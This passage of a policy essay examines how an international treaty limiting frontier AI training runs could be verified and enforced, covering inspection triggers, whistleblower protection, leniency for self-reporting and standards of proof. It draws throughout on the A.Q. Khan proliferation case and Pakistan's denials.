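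Under the proposed rule, a monitoring network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, and an unexplained anomaly would trigger an inspection of the site. If a similar rule had covered centrifuges, the IAEA's tracing of Iran's contaminated parts in November 2003 could have led to an inspection at Kahuta without a request from Washington. Bush would not have had to accuse an ally, and Musharraf could have told his generals that the treaty left him no choice.

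The draft treaty would make this much harder. A challenge inspection would need the consent of every member of the treaty's executive council, which would at first be just the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory or an ally's. Permanent monitoring would still cover declared data centres, so the veto matters most for undeclared sites, where a state would be most likely to hide a training run.

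False alarms are the main difficulty with automatic triggers. Suppose that inspectors monitor 1,000 data centres, one of which is hiding a violation. Their sensors catch 90 per cent of violations but also flag 1 per cent of innocent sites each year. They would flag about 11 sites a year, and each would have about an 8 per cent chance of being the violator. That is high enough to justify a visit but far too low to justify a penalty. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the question of where to set the triggers to later work, and powerful states would fight over it.

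A patron could also step in after the inspection, by blocking penalties or delaying the inspectors' report. But it would then be protecting its ally against findings that inspectors had already made, which is harder than never asking questions. Routine inspections can also be carried out without accusing anyone. For 13 years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and checked the trucks that left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah.

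### Protecting the people who talk

The draft would protect employees, suppliers and officials who report a violation in good faith, cancel any secrecy agreement that forbids such reports, and treat retaliation as a breach by the state. Members would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Neither the Non-Proliferation Treaty nor IAEA safeguards protect informants from their own governments.

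*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes paying whistleblowers. The US financial regulator, the SEC, gives them 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Baker and colleagues would reward only reports that investigators can confirm, to discourage false ones. They also suggest that all relevant employees meet inspectors regularly and for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell from the meetings who has talked.

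Protection could matter even if it made people only modestly more willing to talk. In the earlier example, if 20 people each had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a covert run, there would be an 82 per cent chance that none of them did. If protection raised each person's chance of reporting to 3 per cent, the chance that nobody reported would fall to 54 per cent. With 200 people, it would fall from 13 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

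Some people in Pakistan were willing to complain, such as the Atomic Energy Commission's scientists, and an outside channel would have let someone beyond the government see their warnings. It would probably not have produced many more warnings, because most people in the programme were proud of the bomb, and talking to foreigners about KRL would have looked like treason. The same loyalty could protect a national AI company from informants, and the draft concedes that paying them may look like paying people to betray their country.

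Companies may also need fewer people as AI systems do more of the research. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of training AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A company could remove that behaviour, but whoever did so would be a possible witness.

### The price of owning up

Strict responsibility gives governments a new reason to keep quiet. A government that discovers a covert run it had no part in would be reporting its own violation if it reported the company, whereas under a rule that depends on knowledge it could report the company and expect no penalty.

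Suppose the penalty is 10 units and a hidden run has a 30 per cent chance of being discovered. The expected penalty for hiding is then 3, so a government that cares only about the penalty will report a run only if the treaty gives a discount of more than 70 per cent for doing so. If the treaty also doubles the penalty for concealment, the expected penalty for hiding rises to 6, and a discount of just over 40 per cent is enough. A strict rule therefore needs both a discount for early disclosure and an extra penalty for hiding.

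The current proposals provide only parts of this. Baker and colleagues list responses of increasing severity, from a request for clarification to a temporary shutdown of computers or a partial penalty. Daley wants states to agree in advance on what counts as a serious breach and on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or the loss of access to each other's markets. The draft treaty comes closest to leniency in allowing a run that a government has reported and halted to resume if the treaty's technical body approves. It lists the same possible punishments for a state that came forward as for one that was caught.

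European competition law has a more developed approach, under which the first company to reveal a secret cartel can avoid its fine entirely. A state might earn similar treatment for a breach of an AI training limit by reporting it before inspectors asked, stopping the run, opening its records and having the company delete the model under supervision. Without the deletion requirement, a company could train and use the model, and its government could simply apologise afterwards. But nobody knows how to prove that a company has deleted every copy of a file.

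A promise of leniency might have been most useful in early 1999, when Musharraf heard that North Koreans were visiting KRL, because he could have reported Khan knowing what penalty Pakistan would face. When he warned journalists in 2004 about what Pakistan could suffer if it admitted official involvement, there was no published scale of penalties to check his warning against. Still, a government that believed its bomb was at stake might have lied however lenient the penalty.

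### How much proof is enough

In 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. According to Daley, each government based its number on how much doubt it would accept, rather than getting it from the seismologists. The two governments eventually signed a treaty that left out underground tests.

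Governments would have to make the same kind of choice about covert training. They could require little evidence to order an inspection and much more to impose a severe penalty. The table gives one possible scale and shows when Pakistan would have reached each step.

| Response | Evidence that might be enough | When Pakistan reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for an explanation | A credible report | 1998, when American and Japanese officials asked about Khan and North Korea |
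| Inspection and interviews | Physical evidence pointing to a site | November 2003, when the IAEA traced Iran's contaminated parts |
| Penalty for the violation | Proof that it happened, whoever knew | February 2004, when Musharraf announced the sales |
| Heavier penalty for complicity | Proof beyond reasonable doubt that leaders knew or approved | Not reached on the public evidence |

The United States applied something like the standard in the last row to the whole affair. Because it had no proof against Pakistan's top officials, it did not penalize the state, even for the sales that Pakistan had admitted. A strict rule would have separated the question of whether the sales took place from the question of whether top officials knew about them.

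The draft treaty has the opposite problem. It allows a member to take "protective actions", including military strikes on data centres, on "credible evidence" that a state or company is building superintelligence or is about to. These actions are supposed to be a last resort, but the executive council reviews them only afterwards. Combined with the presumption that anyone training above the limit is aiming at superintelligence, this could let a government bomb a data centre on evidence too weak to convict its owner of fraud. The threat is meant to deter violations, and a slow inquiry might finish after the training did. Giving inspectors the right to enter within 24 hours would be a far safer way to avoid that delay.

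### Trading blame for closure

Washington's approach in 2004 is still defensible. If Washington had pressed Musharraf over who had known about the network, it might have lost his help, and the network collapsed within months without that pressure. A trial of generals might have taken years and ended without a verdict.

This argument is stronger for AI, because a company can copy a trained model quickly. Daley points out that a system that detects a run only after the model has been trained and copied "provides information, not a warning". If a government offered to stop a run today on the condition that nobody asked about its ministers, other governments would have good reason to accept.

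Washington accepted Pakistan's denial without getting enough in return. It never got to question Khan. It also made the deal case by case, so other countries could conclude that the terms depended on how useful a country was to Washington. A better bargain would have given outsiders access to the laboratory and to Khan in exchange for not pursuing the generals' role, and would have reopened that question if new evidence appeared. In January 2009 Washington did warn that Pakistan could face worse penalties if such evidence emerged, but the warning gave it no new way to find the evidence.

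Strict responsibility would make such bargains easier. A government could acknowledge that it had broken the treaty and accept a reduced penalty while still insisting that it had known nothing, and other governments would not have to pretend to believe its denial.

### States that refuse, and states too strong to punish

Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a stricter version would not have bound it either. The states most tempted to hide a training run may likewise refuse to sign a treaty that imposes strict responsibility and foreign inspections.

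The draft would penalize states that refuse to join. Members could buy AI chips from one another but would normally deny them to outsiders. This restriction has a better chance of working than export controls did against Khan, because so few companies make advanced chips. It would work poorly against China, which is building its own supply chain, and not at all against the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

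A less demanding treaty might attract more signatures. Daley's example would require the United States and China to declare large training runs in advance and accept monitoring of them, but would not limit their size. A government that could train whatever it liked would have less reason to hide a run, and hiding one would itself be a violation. Even this treaty depends on both countries preferring warning to surprise. Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

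None of the proposals explains what would happen if the denial came from Washington or Beijing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes strong political will and leaves enforcement aside. The draft treaty lets either power veto an inspection of its own sites, and lists sanctions that neither could easily impose on the other. If American intelligence found a covert training run in China, or Chinese intelligence found one in the United States, the government that found it would have to choose, much as Bush did over Pakistan, between accusing a country whose cooperation it needed and accepting a denial it did not believe.
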